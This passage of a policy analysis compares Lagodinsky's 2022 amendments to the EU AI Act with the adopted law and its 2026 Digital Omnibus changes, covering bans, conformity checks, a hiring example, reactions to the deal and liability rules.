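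Parliament's position included measuring energy use, but the Act doesn't require this for high-risk systems. Instead, the Commission must ask for technical standards on saving energy, and companies can sign up to voluntary codes. Providers of general-purpose models must document their known or estimated energy consumption, though open-source models are mostly exempt. The Commission must report on energy-efficiency standards for these models by August 2028, and then every four years.

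Lagodinsky's amendments contain little else about general-purpose AI. The most important, IMCO-LIBE 1424, would have classed a system as high-risk if its uses are "undetermined or indeterminate", such as a chatbot that can draft a poem or a dismissal letter. All the duties for high-risk systems would then have applied to the chatbot, including the outside check and the energy measurements, even if people used it only for poems. The Act instead has separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers must, among other things, document the model and publish a summary of its training content, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

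### Cost and duplication

Lagodinsky's amendments would have been expensive to follow. A hiring program would have had to go through six checks before it screened any applicants. The provider would have had to do a preliminary self-assessment (1457) and an impact assessment (1671), and pay for an outside conformity assessment (2160). The employer would then have had to do its own impact assessment (1671), get a certificate from another outside body (1561), and do a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR (1562). He also proposed deleting a rule that a provider's quality management should be proportionate to its size (1939), which would have burdened small companies most.

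The checks look at different things. A provider can't know whether an employer will use its program to shortlist pilots or to reject warehouse staff automatically. Data protection law also doesn't cover some possible harms, such as effects on a group rather than on an individual. Lagodinsky also tried to limit the paperwork by having deployers do the two impact assessments together and publish them as one document. But the employer's certificate is hard to defend, since an independent body would already have examined the same product.

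The Act handles the overlap similarly, letting the rights assessment complement the data protection assessment. A later wording, in *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, lets deployers cross-reference the two and apparently reflects the 2026 amendments to the Act.

Outside checks also faced a practical objection. The Commission wrote in recital 64 of its proposal that certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the risks of these AI systems, so it made sense to start with self-assessment. Lagodinsky replied by proposing to build up the capacity before the law applied (684), which now looks optimistic. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected" and attributes this to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity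 assessment. If the EU couldn't get the lighter system ready on time, universal outside checks would probably have taken even longer.

### A job applicant under both versions

Suppose a private logistics company uses a program to rank 200 applicants for a warehouse job. Its recruiter looks only at the top 20, and the company rejects a woman ranked 140th. Software that filters applications or evaluates candidates is high-risk in both versions.

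| | Lagodinsky's June 2022 amendments | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the program | Assess its effects on applicants' rights, consult affected groups and unions, and publish the results | No fundamental rights impact assessment |
| Outside check | Certificate from an independent body | None; the provider assesses its own product |
| Registration | The company registers its use | Only the provider registers |
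| Human oversight | By competent, trained and independent staff | By competent, trained staff with the necessary authority |
| When she applies | Tell her about the program and her rights, and let her refuse it | Tell her that the company uses it |
| When it rejects her | Explain the decision in detail without being asked | Explain the program's role and the main elements of the decision if she asks |
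| If she disagrees | Let her object, and run a free online complaints system | No such duty |
| If she goes to the authority | First reply in three months, decision in six | No deadline |
| If she goes to court | Compensation for harm from a breach; a non-profit can act for her | No right to compensation in the Act itself |

The Act also requires the company to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the program and keep its logs for at least six months. The company probably has to do a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR too, but it doesn't have to publish the assessment.

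Lagodinsky wanted member states to be able to ban or limit AI at work, by law or through collective agreements, and he expressly included recruitment (2963). The Act lets them adopt rules that are more favourable to "workers", a term that may or may not include job applicants.

Suppose the program marked the woman down for a two-year career gap she had spent caring for a child. Under Lagodinsky's version, the company would have had to tell her when it rejected her how much the gap counted and whether similar applicants without one had done better. Under the Act, she has to ask for an explanation. The company could hardly claim that the program played a minor role, since nobody looked at her application. But it might answer only that the program ranked applicants by experience and that her rank was too low. It is unclear whether the phrase "main elements" entitles her to more.

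The difference could decide a lawsuit, because EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination. The explanation Lagodinsky proposed would have given her those facts in the rejection letter, while under the Act she may never learn that the gap mattered.

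## What he said during the talks and how the result was judged

Lagodinsky presented both Parliament's position of June 2023 and the much weaker final law of 2024 as successes for his group. Digital rights campaigners and some members of his group thought the final law had failed on facial recognition, the subject of his strictest amendments.

### Before and during the trilogues

His earliest known statement from the talks comes from a meeting in Parliament on biometric mass surveillance, described in Patrick Breyer's undated press release *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*. Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP, moderated the meeting, and Benifei was one of its ten hosts. Svenja Hahn, a German Renew MEP, said at the meeting that Parliament was still working on its position and that only Germany opposed the technology in the Council, because of its coalition agreement. The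 meeting therefore took place between late 2021, when the German parties concluded that agreement, and spring 2023.

Lagodinsky said that even "our conservative friends", interpreted in the press release as Renew, accepted a ban on mass surveillance but not yet the need for a "catalogue", and he called this "the new field of battle". The "catalogue" was most likely a list of separately banned practices, like the one in his June 2022 amendments. A general ban on "mass surveillance" would leave police and courts to decide what the term covers. Emotion recognition at a border post, for example, examines one traveller at a time, so the authorities could argue that it isn't mass surveillance.

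In June 2023, Parliament moved partly towards a catalogue of bans, with separate bans on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and predictive policing. On the day of the vote, Lagodinsky said in a Greens/EFA press release that the compromise achieved "a reasonable balance between responsible regulation and appropriate incentives for innovation". He listed bans on biometric mass surveillance, on AI that recognises emotions, gender or sexual orientation, and on predictive policing. He claimed that "all of these bans were not part of the Commission proposal" and called them "a big win for our group".

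This is true of everything on the list except biometric mass surveillance. The Commission had already proposed a limited ban on live facial recognition, and Benifei had criticised its exceptions and loopholes at Breyer's meeting. Lagodinsky could reply that a ban with such large exceptions doesn't prevent mass surveillance, so Parliament's full ban on live identification was new. But anyone who read only his statement would think the Commission hadn't proposed any ban on live facial recognition.

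The statement also makes Parliament's partial bans on emotion recognition and on searches of recorded footage sound broader than they were. The Greens share the credit with the rapporteurs, who had proposed the ban on predictive policing before Lagodinsky did.

There is little public record of what Lagodinsky said about the Act during the trilogues, which ran from June to December 2023. Public promises make it harder for negotiators to trade one demand for another, so they have a reason to keep quiet. Without a fuller record, outsiders cannot tell which of Parliament's bans he defended hardest or which he was willing to give up.

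### Reactions to the December deal

EDRi responded the day after the deal in *EU AI Act* (2023), where its policy adviser Sarah Chander acknowledged "some limited gains for human rights" but called the law "mostly a shell of the AI law Europe really needs". EDRi objected most to the police and migration exemptions and to letting developers decide that their own systems aren't high-risk. It conceded that the conditions for live facial recognition were narrower than the governments had wanted.

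One gain in EDRi's summary of the deal, that police could search recorded footage only for suspects of serious crimes, soon disappeared. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of campaign groups, reported in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that negotiators had deleted a limit to serious cross-border crimes in later "technical" discussions, under pressure from governments. The coalition said France, which was preparing for the Paris Olympics, had reportedly led this push.

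In January 2024, Hahn publicly protested the late changes, which she said weren't part of the original agreement. They were already in the legal text drafted by 22 December, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*. Hahn objected that police could now use facial recognition on recordings without court approval. Under the adopted Act, they can do so only for the first identification of a potential suspect. The changes still weakened the rules on recorded footage, the "time machine" that Lagodinsky had warned about in 2022.

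The German law professor Hacker (2023) was more positive about the deal. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, he congratulated the lawmakers and called the agreement extremely important, partly because it showed that the EU could still regulate technology. But he criticised parts of it, including the definition of AI and the treatment of general-purpose and open-source models.

### His verdict on the final law

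When Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, Lagodinsky called it "a quantum leap towards ethical and sustainable AI governance" in another Greens/EFA press release. He conceded that the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust", but said that the group had substantially improved on the Commission's proposal. He credited the group's efforts with these gains:

- bans on emotion recognition for students and employees, on some predictive policing and on some categorisation of citizens
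- tighter rules on facial recognition
- mandatory fundamental rights impact assessments for some deployers
- environmental obligations

He added that AI used for migration purposes counts as high-risk. The Commission had already proposed that classification, and he had wanted to ban some of these uses.

Lagodinsky was more careful in this statement than in the one from June 2023. He accurately wrote of "certain instances" of predictive policing and "certain" deployers. The statement is weakest on the environment, where the Act mostly requires providers of general-purpose models to document their energy use. He also did not mention the late change on recorded footage.

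The press release doesn't record how he voted. He very probably voted in favour, since he welcomed the law that day as his group's negotiator.

Lagodinsky's Greens/EFA group was not united on the Act. Its members Patrick Breyer and Marcel Kolaja, both Pirates, announced that they would vote against it. In *Pirates*, Breyer argued that Parliament had set out to ban biometric mass surveillance and was "ending up legitimising it". He called the Act an "instruction manual" for governments that want to introduce the technology. Kolaja was glad to have negotiated rules for software that monitors students during online exams, but thought that the law's negatives outweighed its positives.

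### Was the compromise worth accepting?

Van Sparrentak argued in the same press release as Lagodinsky that the law would protect people against discrimination, surveillance and AI-generated disinformation, and that the largest models would face testing and transparency rules. She also promised that Europeans would "never again stand empty handed against a computer", as happened in the Dutch child benefits scandal, when the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. This promise goes too far, because the Act gives people no right to compensation or to a decision on their complaint.

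A better argument for accepting the deal in March 2024 is that rejecting it would have left live facial recognition by police subject only to data protection rules and national laws, not a full ban. Reclaim Your Face itself wrote that member states were already using facial recognition on recordings "with abandon". Employees would also have lost the ban on emotion recognition at work. The Parliament elected that June would have handled any new talks. The Greens had fewer seats in it, and it voted in 2026 to postpone large parts of the Act.

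Breyer in effect replies that a law full of exceptions can be worse than no law, because a government that had hesitated to use facial recognition can now point to EU rules that allow it. This could well happen, but each country must still pass its own law before its police can use live identification, so opponents can fight it in 27 national parliaments. If only a few countries pass such laws, the Act will have restrained the technology more than it spread it. The case for accepting the deal therefore seems stronger, even for someone who shares Breyer's view of surveillance.

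The Pirates could also vote against the Act without endangering the parts they liked, because the majority for it was so large. Lagodinsky had negotiated for the whole group, and if he had opposed the result, other groups would have had less reason to make concessions to him in future.

### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed separately in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. A rejected job applicant could have used the directive to find out how a hiring program had ranked her.

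The Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, as Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive* (2025) reports. Two months later, Lagodinsky (2025), in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, accused the Commission of "surrendering" rather than simplifying. He made two main arguments:

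1. Existing law leaves gaps. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with defective products, but AI can also cause harm when nothing is defective, for instance because a company didn't instruct its users properly.
2. Businesses need legal certainty. Without common rules, a company can't know which of 27 national legal systems it will face, and this discourages investment.

The first argument is stronger. The product liability rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination, so they wouldn't help someone refused a loan by a biased program. The second is weaker because the directive would mainly have harmonised rules on evidence. Countries would have kept their own laws on fault and damages, and could have adopted rules more favourable to victims.

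Supporters of withdrawing the AI liability directive, including Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, argued that more liability rules could stifle innovation. Many members of Parliament agreed. In May 2025, the internal market committee rejected the directive by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*.

In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports renewed calls for liability rules in October 2026 after incidents involving AI agents. Jahangir also interviewed Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left.

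### His opinion on the Digital Omnibus

By April 2025, Lagodinsky was representing JURI in Parliament's working group on the implementation and enforcement of the Act. That November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would change the Act before most of its duties for high-risk AI systems took effect. JURI chose him to write its opinion on the proposal.

The committee adopted the opinion on 24 February 2026 by 18 votes to 6, with Lagodinsky in favour. Its 59 amendments, printed in the European Parliament report on the bill, include several that would have made the Commission's proposal stricter:

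- a ban on AI systems that can generate sexual images of people without their consent, and on those that generate child sexual abuse material
- fixed start dates for the high-risk duties, where the Commission wanted to be able to set them depending on when technical standards were ready
- keeping the duty to register systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules
- no extra time for existing AI systems to start marking the content they generate
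- a deadline of August 2029 for existing high-risk systems to comply, even if nobody has significantly changed them
- direct access to technical documentation for public bodies that protect fundamental rights

Other amendments would have loosened the Act. Very small companies would have had two more years to comply, and some of their internal systems would have been exempt. Another amendment would have let a listed system escape the high-risk rules if a human meaningfully reviews its output. It wouldn't have freed most hiring or credit-scoring programs, because the Act always treats listed systems that profile people as high-risk. But it still went against Lagodinsky's 2022 aim of protecting people from decisions that an official formally makes but software largely determines.

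Not all of this should be attributed to Lagodinsky, because the opinion was a committee text, and members from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) to The Left voted for it. The text also contradicts itself, since one recital includes a promise not to alter the timelines for compliance, while other amendments set later dates. Rapporteurs often vote for a text with amendments they dislike in order to save the rest.

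The parts most likely to be his own are those already in the 2 February draft. DDG's *The European Parliament Is Already Moving Toward a Targeted Revision* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions a ban on "nudification" software and a wider definition of AI that would explicitly cover agents (systems that act on their own). The committee kept the ban but addressed agents only in a recital.

Lagodinsky also had to declare which registered lobbyists had contributed to the opinion. His list includes Volkswagen, OpenAI, Adobe, the job site Indeed, the German digital industry association Bitkom, the consumer organisation vzbv and the Mozilla Foundation. It includes none of the digital rights groups that had campaigned for his bans in 2022. The list doesn't show what each lobbyist asked for, so it can't prove that companies got the looser rules they wanted.

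### What the 2026 law changed

Van Sparrentak and the Czech Pirate Markéta Gregorová, not Lagodinsky, negotiated the Omnibus for Greens/EFA and spoke for the group when the talks stalled in April. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), they accused the EPP of delaying a deal in order to win exemptions for industry. Negotiators reached agreement on 7 May, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council approved it later that month.

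The most important change delays two sets of duties. Those for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and border control, move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council had both backed these dates before the talks, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*. They wanted fixed dates, which JURI had also proposed, so that companies would know when to comply.

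The law also bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to the recitals in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), the ban covers systems intended for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material because the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. JURI's wording didn't include these conditions, so it could have banned an ordinary image generator that someone managed to misuse. Parliament's culture committee and the two lead committees had also called for a ban.

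The final law is stricter on staff training than JURI's version. Companies must still take measures to promote their employees' knowledge of AI, though they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. JURI would only have required the Commission and governments to support such measures.

The table shows what the Omnibus did to the points in Lagodinsky's statement of March 2024.

| What he pointed to in March 2024 | After the 2026 law |
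|---|---|
| Bans on emotion recognition at work and in education, some predictive policing and some categorisation | In force since February 2025 |
| Tighter rules on live facial recognition by police | In force since February 2025 |
| Authorisation for police searches of recorded footage | Delayed to December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Delayed to December 2027 |
| Energy documentation for general-purpose models | Not delayed |
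| High-risk duties for AI used in migration | Delayed to December 2027 |

The bans therefore stayed in place, but the duties meant to protect people from uses he had failed to get banned will start 16 months late. For example, a company that scores loan applicants doesn't have to do a rights assessment until they start.

Campaigners and critics of regulation both disliked the result. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, calls it a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo says the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only give the EU more time. The two criticisms are compatible, since a delay leaves people unprotected for longer without making the rules easier to follow once they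 apply.

Some of the Act's transparency duties started in August 2026, and enforcement has become the main dispute. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.
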